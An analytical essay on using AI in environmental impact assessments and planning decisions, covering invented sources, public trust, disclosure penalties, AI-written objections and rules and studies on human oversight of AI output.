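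English courts might deal with false evidence more directly. Since the Court of Appeal's 2004 ruling in E v Home Secretary, a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the person complaining was not responsible for the mistake, and the mistake played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning. The non-existence of a study fits this description unusually well. However, English judges do not expect an environmental statement to be perfect. They have long treated consultation as a way of exposing its gaps, and they let the authority decide whether the information is adequate unless its decision is unreasonable.

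### Rules and public comments

Agencies face similar risks when they use AI to write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. An agency must give reasons for a regulation, and courts judge the regulation by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. At the hearing in Hennepin County, the government's lawyer suggested that not every programme would have to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper wrote in the opinion that this qualification came from the lawyer, not HHS, and that the notices contained nothing like it. For the same reason, an agency that publishes AI-written reasons without checking them cannot count on its lawyers to supply better ones in court.

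False sources can also undermine public consultation. Before making most regulations, a US agency must publish its proposal and invite comments, and courts have held since the 1970s that it must disclose the important data it relied on. If a cited study does not exist, commenters cannot criticise its methods and can only report that they failed to find it, and some will assume that they made a mistake in searching.

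A US federal agency must respond to every significant public comment on a proposed rule. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered one objection, about what would happen if some of the states covered by the rule dropped out. An agency could lose in the same way if its comment-sorting software missed a single significant comment, such as a letter about a goose roost, however accurate the software was on average.

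## Does doubt about AI weaken the legitimacy of an assessment?

An assessment has normative legitimacy if people ought to accept its result by the standards of law or morality, and empirical legitimacy if they do accept it. For example, a court can uphold a wind farm's impact assessment while local villagers still regard it as a sham. Opinion surveys can measure only empirical legitimacy.

Doubt alone cannot make a sound goose count unsound, but it can also matter to normative legitimacy. English judges will overturn a decision if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased, even if there was no bias. Appearances therefore count in law, but only as an informed person would see them. A similar approach seems right for AI. If a villager asks which software counted the geese and gets no answer, the complaint is fair even if the count is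 correct. But villagers who reject the assessment because they believe, against all the evidence, that someone rigged the software have not shown that anything is wrong with it.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in politics and governments responding to them, and output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process of turning input into policy is competent, accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects.

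Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, but their questions also suit a wind farm.

- Input: could the farmers and birdwatchers influence the decision, and did the authority respond to what they said?
- Throughput: did the report explain how the ecologists counted the geese, and could anyone question them about it?
- Output: do the turbines produce the promised electricity, and do the geese come back?

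Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that a good process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of public participation, but a bad process casts doubt on both. Scholars often assume that good results and participation, by contrast, can make up for each other's absence. AI mostly enters an assessment during the process, or throughput, when consultants write the report and officials review it. If the theory is right, an authority will get little credit for using AI well but will lose a lot of legitimacy by using it carelessly. Villagers who learn that nobody checked the software that sorted their letters have reason to doubt both that anyone heard them and that the authority had the facts.

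Schmidt and Wood add that throughput is indispensable when a policy's results are uncertain in the short term. This is normally the case in an impact assessment, so at first people can judge only how the authority made its decision.

### Credible, salient and fair

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) looked at how research and assessments get used in decisions. Its framework, summarised in *From regional climate models to usable information*, sets three requirements for the information itself. Information is credible if it meets scientific standards, salient if it is relevant to what people need to decide, and legitimate if the people who produced it were unbiased and took account of the values and concerns of everyone involved. This use of "legitimate" is narrower than the usual one, and "fairly produced" is a clearer name for it. Information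 has to meet all three requirements well enough at the same time.

A goose forecast is not credible if nobody has tested the model. It is not salient if it gives average deaths per year when the reserve's managers want to know whether the flock will return after a hard winter. It is not fairly produced if the developer alone chose the survey dates.

People can doubt an AI's accuracy ("it makes things up") or its fairness ("it belongs to the developer"), and these doubts need different answers. A test on 1,000 labelled photographs may settle doubts about accuracy, but not about fairness. If an authority answers every complaint with an accuracy figure, residents who doubt the AI's fairness will remain as suspicious as before.

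The requirements can also conflict. Letting farmers choose which fields to survey would make the work fairer and probably more relevant, but the fields they choose may be a poor statistical sample. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends joint fact-finding as one way to balance the three requirements.

### How doubt could spoil shared facts

In joint fact-finding, parties with different interests work together to establish the facts for a decision. The developer, the reserve's managers, the farmers, the birdwatchers and the planning authority might agree in September on who will count the geese, from where and on which dates. After that, none of them can easily dismiss the count as the other side's work.

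Nooteboom thinks the formal procedure encourages this kind of cooperation even before the procedure starts. Authorities know that an assessment will later expose their plans to public view, so they have a motive to work with others early. He calls this the preventive effect and sees two points at which AI could undermine it.

The first is inside the group, where Nooteboom's condition that all members must trust an AI before they use it is hard to meet. If each of the five parties has an 80% chance of accepting the software and decides independently, the chance that all five accept it is only 33% (0.8⁵). Even if each has a 95% chance, it is 77%. Real parties influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly requiring unanimity lowers the odds of acceptance.

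The second is when the group presents its findings to everybody else. Five people who meet every month can keep track of flight counts, weather and avoidance rates, but thousands of residents do not have the time. The group therefore has to simplify, and opponents then only have to point to something it seems to have overlooked. "About 40 geese a year" omits the range of 20 to 60 and the assumption that 98% of the geese will avoid the blades. Even if the full report discusses both, opponents can still truthfully write in a leaflet that the summary leaves them out. AI makes that leaflet easier to write, because claiming that a machine made up the figure takes far fewer words than explaining how ecologists checked the machine.

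Nooteboom adds that this can happen even if the AI is not manipulative. It may be enough that some people believe it favours its designers' interests. They form such beliefs partly online and bring them along when they join the committee.

He offers no case in which a false belief about AI made joint fact-finding fail, so this is a hypothesis from an experienced practitioner. How much damage a doubt does probably depends on when it arises. If the farmers say in September that they do not trust bird-recognition software, the group can hire people with telescopes instead and lose only money. If they say so in April, when the geese have left and the winter's only count comes from the software, the group has no shared facts until the next season. The group also does not seem to need everyone to trust the software. A farmer who distrusts it can still accept its count if an observer he chose has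 checked a sample.

### Four combinations of reliability and belief

Whether an AI is reliable and whether people believe that it is are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | People believe the AI is reliable | People believe it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | Sound findings inform the decision, but checking may lapse | People reject sound findings |
| It is unreliable | Errors inform the decision and nobody objects | People reject the errors, and perhaps sound work along with them |

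The best case is AI that is both reliable and believed. Nooteboom expects that if people widely trusted AI to make few mistakes, developers would find it harder to escape the political consequences of an unwelcome finding. But an authority that trusts the software may stop checking it, and then it will not notice if the software gets worse. People may also start to trust software that counts geese well to judge whether losing 40 of them matters.

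People may reject AI-generated information even when it is reliable. Suppose the software correctly records 1,140 flights over the site, but the villagers don't believe the figure. The authority can pay for another winter's survey, fall back on an older and worse estimate, or approve the project anyway. If it approves the project, the villagers won't accept the decision, though it may deserve acceptance. Doubt can also help the developer. If the software finds a roost where four turbines are planned, the developer has a reason to call the software unreliable.

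People can trust an assessment that is unreliable. Suppose the noise software includes only six of the wind farm's twelve turbines, but everybody is satisfied with its prediction of 38 decibels and the authority approves the project. An opinion poll taken that week would show high trust in the assessment. Nooteboom warns that an AI the mainstream trusts could become highly influential even if someone has manipulated it. If a meter at the farmhouse reads 41 decibels once the turbines are running, people may well stop believing the authority's other assessments too.

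When a machine-written chapter is unreliable and people don't believe it, their scepticism keeps them from relying on it, but the authority has paid for a useless chapter and must start again. People who reject an invented study may also reject the ecologist's careful hand count on the next page. Those who noticed the missing turbines will be able to recognise a good chapter next time, but those who objected only because a machine wrote it will reject a good machine-written chapter too.

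A campaign to raise public trust in AI would therefore help where people reject sound software and do harm where they already accept faulty software. The authority needs to test whether the software works and separately survey what people believe about it.

### How people rate public decisions made with AI

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment in Germany in which 572 people judged ways of setting the European Union's annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI decided alone, and in a third politicians chose among options an AI had suggested.

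Respondents tended to see decisions made by the AI alone as illegitimate. They rated decisions by politicians highest on input legitimacy, measured by how democratic the decisions seemed. But Starke and Lünich found no difference in how people rated the process or its results between politicians working alone and politicians choosing among the AI's suggestions.

The mixed arrangement is the closest to a planning authority that reads an AI-assisted report and then decides for itself. The result is fairly reassuring for such an authority, though not completely. The experiment detected no difference, but there may still be one, and respondents did think the AI's involvement made the decision less democratic. The experiment is also older than ChatGPT, so people may now picture something quite different when they read "AI". Starke and Lünich warn that voters may reject even a fair, transparent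 system that produces good results.

In a 2023 article, the public administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen described two experiments on automated decisions, involving a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining a decision raised trust more than giving people access to the algorithm did, and some of that trust extended to the human official, though the effects differed between the two scenarios. For the wind farm, this suggests that villagers would gain little confidence from access to the noise model's code and more from a paragraph explaining how it reached 38 decibels. However, a convincing paragraph would raise their confidence even if the figure were wrong.

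AI can also be part of a process that people find more acceptable. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as fair. They recruited 181 online workers to consider proposals such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preference. Some first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some used a display that placed interviewees on a chart by how much an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking on an interviewee brought up a short life story and recordings of that person's voice.

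People who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of others. They did not consistently become more curious about people they disagreed with or more willing to talk to them, and the display sometimes drew attention to divisions. No group heard the same stories without AI, so the benefit may have come from the human voices. AI made it practical to conduct more than 90 long interviews in two days. A planning authority could interview farmers and birdwatchers in a similar way, but the recordings would not replace a hearing.

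### The cost of disclosing AI use

People say they want openness about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation mattered most in building trust in AI used by public bodies. But people often have less trust in those who admit to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found this in all thirteen of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants.

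*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an account from the researchers' university, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had been used only for proofreading. The overall pattern was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent studies suggest a similar problem in journalism.

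Being found out was worse. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves.

Schilke and Reimann (2026) explore the reasons in a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Half also saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in the director was 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others. If the scores were normally distributed, a random person who saw no mention of AI would trust the director more than a random person from the other group about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 0.8 points.

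The results fitted a sequence in which people first see the use of AI as unusual, then infer that the user is less committed and less sincere, and so trust them less. In written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, one respondent complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". Schilke and Reimann expect this loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes routine, because people will no longer find it odd.

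Until then, the trust penalty for disclosure gives consultants a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose that disclosing it lowers trust in a consultancy by 18 points and that being caught hiding it lowers trust by 30 (the second figure is invented). If the chance of being caught is q, a consultancy that hides its use of AI loses 30q points on average, which is less than 18 whenever q is below 60%. Considering trust alone, a consultancy that thinks it will probably go undetected therefore does better by saying nothing. It also ignores the harm to other consultancies, which villagers may start to suspect once they catch one hiding its use of AI.

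### From an experiment to a planning dispute

The participants in these experiments read a short description or used a tool for a while, then answered questions, and none of them was going to live next to the turbines. In a real dispute, people may argue for years, read the other side's leaflets, hear from neighbours, and perhaps watch a barrister question the acoustician. These differences could make the effect of a disclosure larger or smaller, and the experiments described here don't show which.

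Another difference is that students usually begin with some trust in their professor, while the villagers may have very little in a consultant whom the developer is paying. The villagers therefore have less trust to lose, but a note about AI could also confirm what they already suspected. Even if they trust the consultant less, they may not reject the procedure. A villager could think poorly of the consultant and still accept a decision that the authority reached after a fair hearing.

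People with a stake in a decision probably care most about the outcome. In 2019, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported a large set of experiments in which getting the decision they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted it. Fulay and colleagues, by contrast, start from the view that acceptance depends more on a fair process than on the result. If the experimental finding holds for wind farms, most committed opponents would reject the approval whether or not AI had helped to write the report, and the use of AI would only give them another argument. Disclosing the use of AI would matter more to people who had not made up their minds, and to members of a joint fact-finding group who still needed to reach agreement.

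The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can lower trust and that exposure lowers it more. But the researchers measured ratings, not how people respond to a planning notice, so the results are only weak evidence of how many objections or lawsuits an authority should expect.

### Was there much trust to lose?

Long before language models existed, developers' consultants wrote impact assessments that many neighbours did not believe. Cashmore and colleagues (2004) observed that EIA appeared to offer more in theory than it had so far delivered in practice. A villower who thinks the developer bought a favourable report is objecting to who paid for it, and that objection would hold even if the consultant had not used AI. If doubt about AI reduces trust that was undeserved, the loss may even be an improvement, because people will start to ask for evidence.

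AI could also make assessments easier to take part in. European Union law requires every EIA report to include a non-technical summary, but the developer's side decides what goes into it. With a chatbot, a farmer can put his own question to a 900-page report, such as whether he will hear the turbines from his bedroom, and ask which page the answer comes from. A farm worker who reads only Polish can ask in Polish. Bond and Dusík's survey respondents expected AI to lead to more readable reports in more languages and better-informed comments from the public. Some also thought that AI might help authorities with few staff to challenge consultants.

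Objectors may gain the most from AI. Few villages can afford an acoustician, and people who have never read a planning policy do not know which complaints an authority is allowed to consider. In November 2025 The Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for objecting to a planning application, rank them by likely impact and draft the letter. Such a tool could strengthen participation and scrutiny, and an authority would find it hard to justify dismissing letters because AI wrote them when AI had also helped with the developer's report.

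Not everyone trusted impact assessment before AI, but low trust can fall further. People who distrust a developer's report may still believe particular things in it, such as a count that a reserve's volunteers have kept for 30 years. If consultants feed that count into an AI system, people who doubt the system may come to doubt the count too.

Most of the benefits are also still only expected. Bond and Dusík's respondents feared that AI would deepen inequalities without open access and training, and a developer can usually buy better software than a parish council. If 500 residents each ask a chatbot to summarise the report, they may also get 500 slightly different summaries, some of them wrong, and arrive at the public meeting without a common account to argue about. Nooteboom's problem of simplification would then be harder to solve, because nobody could correct a summary that only one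 person had seen.

### Objections written by AI

Fung (2025), in *Publicly Available AI Tools Will Change Public Participation*, tested what a member of the public could do with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using an assessment of the draft Liverpool Local Plan. Gemini's summary agreed with the assessment's own. When asked to write as a resident, Gemini drafted a letter about the unequal distribution of green space in the city, with sensible proposals. It also drafted a sharper complaint, as a dissatisfied resident, that the assessment had not used the World Health Organization's stricter air-quality targets.

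Both letters made some fair points, but neither mentioned a particular street or a person's own experience. Gemini also followed the report's wording without analysing its data. Fung worries most that the AI exaggerated the instructions and supplied reasons the user never gave. An official who reads such a letter learns what arguments are available, but not necessarily what the resident thinks.

An AI can read a report and write a page of comments in less than five minutes. At that rate, one person could generate about 100 letters in an eight-hour day, each in the voice of a different resident, and an automated system could produce far more. Creating a false impression of public support or opposition is called astroturfing. As of 2025, Fung had found no reports of AI astroturfing in impact assessment. Hung and colleagues later saw campaign groups using AI to write objections, but those groups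 may well have had real members who fully agreed with the objections.

Public consultations were receiving fake comments before modern chatbots existed. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 American proposal about internet regulation were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7.7 million of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance, more than half of the total. When Weiss later showed people a sample, they did no better than chance at telling these comments from human ones.

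The damage fake letters do depends on how the authority uses them. Planning officers are supposed to judge letters by their reasons rather than their number, so 3,000 copies of one argument should carry about as much weight as a single good letter. The copies still take time to read, and some of Bond and Dusík's respondents feared that opponents would generate statements just to slow agencies down. Elected councillors may also be more swayed by 3,000 letters than they are legally supposed to be.

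An authority could overreact and discard everything that looks machine-written. That would exclude a farmer who knows where the geese roost but used AI to help with the spelling. His letter is useful whoever wrote it, because someone can check the location of the roost in the field. Focusing on checkable facts also deals with much of the astroturfing, since invented residents can repeat an argument but have no local observations of their own. An AI could still invent a roost, and the authority would then waste an ecologist's time checking it.

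### Accusing sound work of being AI-made

Once people know that AI produces false evidence, they can use that knowledge to attack true evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians could win back some support by falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. This worked against written reports but generally not against video.

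An impact assessment is mostly a written report, and its prose cannot prove that the data behind it are real. Suppose an ecologist counted geese herself on 40 mornings, and a campaign group claims that ChatGPT made up her figures. The accusation is easy to make, but to refute it she has to produce notebooks, photographs and perhaps a witness. Schilke and Reimann tested reactions to people who had been correctly exposed as using AI. People who believed a false accusation would presumably react in much the same way, but none of the experiments tested this.

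AI detectors are an unreliable way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote an assessment. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors, which on average wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written. Detectors have changed since then, but a consultancy whose staff write in a second language would still be unwise to rely on one to defend itself against a claim that AI wrote its work.

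Developers can make the same accusation. A company facing 3,000 objections might tell the authority that a chatbot wrote them all, and it would probably be right about some of them. If the authority then spends its time on who wrote what, it can neglect the questions it has to answer, such as how many geese use the northern field.

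## Which checks and rules give good grounds for relying on AI?

Suppose the acoustician adds a note to the wind farm's noise chapter saying, "I used AI to draft this, I have checked it, and I take full responsibility." The note gives the acoustician a reason to be careful, and tells the authority whom to blame if the prediction of 38 decibels is wrong. But it isn't evidence that the software included all twelve turbines. A copy of the turbine table would be, even if unsigned. Most current rules on AI require a statement of responsibility like this note, but few require supporting evidence such as the table.

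### What the rules require

*Principles for use of AI in IA* (Bingham, Bond and colleagues, 2025) sets out the International Association for Impact Assessment's eight principles on AI. One makes humans fully responsible for every use of AI in an assessment. Another requires users to disclose the tool's name, the date and how they used it. Following these two principles lets readers know who is responsible and which tool was used, but it doesn't show that the output is right.

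Two other principles could produce evidence that AI is reliable. Under the first, AI may supplement an official method, such as a standard noise calculation, but may replace it only if a regulator has certified that the AI is scientifically valid. Under the second, experts should independently verify what AI reports from places that are dangerous or hard to reach. However, the principles don't specify how many outputs to verify or how many errors are too many, and Bingham and colleagues state that they are not guidance on application. The association intends to revise the principles at least every two years, so the first revision is due by February 2027.

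The Planning Inspectorate issued guidance on AI for England and Wales in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026, according to the RICS Land Journal. The Welsh Government published its own guidance, *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions*, in June 2026. Under the Inspectorate's guidance, anyone who deliberately uses AI to write or substantially change a submission must declare what they used it for, what checks they made, and that they take responsibility for the content. If several experts contribute to a case, each must make a separate declaration. An inspector cannot tell from the statement "I have checked my response" what the check covered or what it found.

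The Inspectorate's most useful requirement is that a local authority that uses AI to summarise documents must also send the originals. A summary may leave out something the inspector has to consider, such as the only letter that mentions a goose roost, but the inspector can still find it in the originals.

The US Interior Department, which manages public lands and approves many energy projects on them, issued an order on AI on 17 September 2025 (number 3444 in its *Secretary's Orders*). The order creates the post of chief AI officer, as Richards (2025) reports in *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*. It also requires staff to keep a "human in the loop" and retain oversight and accountability, according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The order states that AI has already streamlined environmental reviews. The firm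 advises developers to make sure that agencies document their use of AI, since opponents may exploit doubts about it in court.

In a February 2026 policy on generative AI, the Department of the Interior (2026) told staff to learn how such systems produce text and to use judgement in interpreting it. McInerny and Brandon (2026), in *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consider contract clauses that would make vendors disclose AI use the department had not asked for. Only the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) promises evidence of accuracy, through testing and continuing validation. That evidence would help a reviewer if the department published results for the particular tool and task.

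Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. These powers let people act on an error once they have noticed it. The article requires a second check only when a system identifies a person remotely by face or other bodily features. Two people must then normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 15 is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because it requires makers to declare how accurate the system is.

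Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Those uses include hiring, exams, welfare benefits and policing, but not environmental assessment or planning permission, so the date hardly matters to a planning officer.

### A rule that asks for proof

Of these rules, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 comes closest to requiring evidence that an output is right. American federal courts already make expert witnesses show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. But someone who isn't an expert might simply present what a machine produced. No American rule clearly forbids a police officer from telling the court that ChatGPT thinks the defendant did it, an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin that is reproduced in *Bellin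 on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

The latest draft rule, in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would require anyone presenting AI output without an expert to show that it rests on sufficient data, that the method is reliable, and that the system applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. The noise chapter's missing turbines would matter under the last requirement, because a good acoustic model is not reliably applied when half of its inputs are missing.

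Some people who commented on an earlier draft wanted an expert to explain the AI in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough proof. The committee compromised by normally requiring an expert but letting courts accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. For goose-counting software, I would rather see results from 1,000 labelled photographs than hear an engineer explain how neural networks work. But an ecologist still has to judge whether the photographs resemble those taken on foggy mornings at this reserve.

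The rule is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee recommended no action for now in May 2026, and in June its parent committee sent the draft back for more study, according to Proskauer, a law firm. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule passed, it would govern trials in federal courts, not planning decisions, but a planning authority could already ask a consultant the draft's questions.

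### Oversight that leaves a record

Requiring human oversight can produce evidence if the overseers record what they do. *No Walkovers*, a British Institute of International and Comparative Law article on human rights impact assessments, recommends recording which tool produced each finding, who reviewed it, whether they agreed and what they finally decided. It also recommends periodically reviewing how often people override the AI and how often the AI is wrong.

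The number of overrides is hard to interpret on its own. If an officer reviews 200 AI-written claims and corrects four, the AI may have made only four or five mistakes, or the officer may have barely read the claims. The authority could find out which by planting ten known errors in the officer's copy beforehand, a method software engineers call error seeding.

| Planted errors caught, of 10 | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors in total | Estimated real errors missed |
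|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 16 |

The officer who catches eight of the ten planted errors is finding about 80% of them, so the four real errors found are probably about 80% of all the real errors. With only ten planted errors these estimates are rough, and they assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Somebody must also remove the planted errors before the authority decides anything.

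### Do reviewers need the prompts and the data?

Hung and colleagues argue that a reviewer cannot properly assess AI-written work without knowing the instructions and data that the user gave the AI. Clear instructions and good data leave the AI less to make up, but the finished text doesn't show which parts came from the user and which the AI supplied. Hung and colleagues therefore think a short note is enough for the general public, but reviewers and decision-makers need the prompts and the data. They accept that some of the data may be private, so the parties would have to agree on who sees what.

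The noise chapter supports half of this argument. An officer who had the turbine table would see the error at once, because the table has six rows. The prompt alone would not reveal the error, because it might only be "Write the noise chapter from the attached table", which looks sensible.

Prompts are more useful for showing what the user wanted. "Explain why the noise will be acceptable" and "Assess whether the noise will be acceptable" could produce similar chapters, and an officer would want to know which one the consultant typed. A prompt can also show where a number came from. If nobody gave the AI the figure that 98% of geese avoid turbines, the AI supplied it, and the officer knows to ask for a source.

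But people can find many errors without either. The legal assistant who discovered the false citations in the US health department's funding notices had only the citations and a search engine, not the prompts. A perfect set of prompts would not have made those citations true. In the South African screening experiment, better instructions helped considerably, which supports Hung and colleagues' view that prompts matter, but nearly a quarter of the activities were missed even with the best instructions.

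Prompts are also hard to check in practice. A consultant may exchange hundreds of messages with an AI over several weeks, and the officer would have to read them all or trust the consultant's selection. Running the same prompt again may produce different text, especially after the vendor has updated the model. So "essential" is too strong for the prompts, though I think it is about right for the data. A sensible rule would require consultants to submit the data and assumptions behind every important figure, and to keep the prompts in case the authority asks for them. The Planning Inspectorate requires neither, though an inspector may ask how someone used AI.

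### Source passages, full text or an AI's explanation

An officer with access to the sources still has to find the relevant part. In a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people do this. They gave 162 Americans AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. The third saw an AI's explanation of the answer and could not open the article.

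| What people could consult | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. If people catch a share c of the wrong answers, their overall accuracy minus the share of answers they accept is 0.6c − 0.3. The group with explanations had an accuracy of 80.8% and accepted 86.5% of the answers, so c is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 40%.

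The three groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, and they were equally confident. People who read explanations missed most of the wrong answers but made up for it by accepting nearly all of the right ones. They were also the fastest, so anyone who compared only overall accuracy, confidence and speed would choose explanations without noticing the missed errors.

This would be even easier to overlook if the AI were more accurate. Suppose the same rates held for a report with 200 claims, ten of them false. People reading explanations would miss six false claims and query about four sound ones, making about ten mistakes in total. People reading passages would miss two false claims and query about 30 sound ones, making about 32 mistakes. Overall accuracy would be much higher with explanations, even though the check was meant to find false claims.

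Passages also have a weakness, because three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check an answer. The full text seemed to help more than passages with answers that summarised several parts of an article or listed several things, though the difference was not statistically reliable. A passage or a map is probably enough to check a claim such as "the nearest farmhouse is 600 metres away", but the officer needs the whole document to check one such as "the mitigation measures address all the concerns raised by consultees".

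The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers, and professional reviewers might be harder to persuade. The experiment also put AI explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. An AI that gives the case for and against a claim might mislead people less. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it.

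### Showing the system's uncertainty

Another approach is to have the AI say when it is unsure. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

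Showing people how confident an AI is doesn't always improve their decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them judge when to follow it, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. If the goose software reports low confidence about a blurred bird and the officer can't identify it either, the warning is useful only if the officer can call an ecologist.

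A system's stated confidence should also match how often it is right. The British transport department found that its comment-sorting model assigned near-certain confidence to all its outputs, including the wrong ones. An authority can check the match by counting how many of the outputs labelled "90% sure" were right. If only 70 out of 100 were, the officer should read "90%" as "70%", at least for similar cases.

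### Deciding before seeing the advice

People might rely on AI less blindly if they had to commit to an answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of slowing people down in an experiment with 199 participants. Some participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then change it, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. However, participants most disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

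Deciding before seeing an AI's answer can make people less willing to change their minds without making them better at judging when the AI is right. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. But in another experiment, with 300 people, a two-step procedure increased over-reliance.

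The results may differ so much because a first answer helps only those who have some basis for it. An experienced acoustician who expects 42 decibels will want to know why the software predicts 38, but an officer who guesses 35 will probably just switch to 38. The officer could instead list what the chapter should cover before reading it: twelve turbines, two farmhouses and measurements at night. This requires no knowledge of acoustics and would draw attention to anything missing.

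Even if recording staff's first answers doesn't improve the decision, it lets an authority calculate how often its staff adopt right advice from the AI and resist wrong advice. For this, the authority needs a record of the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, and it needs to find out later whether the AI was right.

### Does a trustworthiness checklist improve decisions?

American intelligence and homeland security officials sponsored a checklist called the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which adapts standards for intelligence reports to AI. Users rate a system from 1 to 4 on each of nine criteria, including its sources, how it shows uncertainty, and whether it offers alternatives. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score well on MAST and the other to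 score badly. Airport security officers used a tool that compared faces with identity photographs, and intelligence analysts used one that summarised news reports to help them find a terrorist plot.

| Tool and measure | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching (146 officers): MAST total, out of 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% |
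| Seconds per decision | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| News summaries (23 analysts): MAST total, out of 36 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Quality of report, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The officers trusted the high-scoring face-matching tool more on one of two questionnaires. They took longer over each decision with it, and their accuracy was not significantly better. The published figures are consistent with a true gain in accuracy of anywhere from slightly below zero to about 4 or 5 percentage points. The analysts' reports were slightly worse with the high-scoring tool, but 23 people are too few to conclude much from this or from the difference in overall trust.

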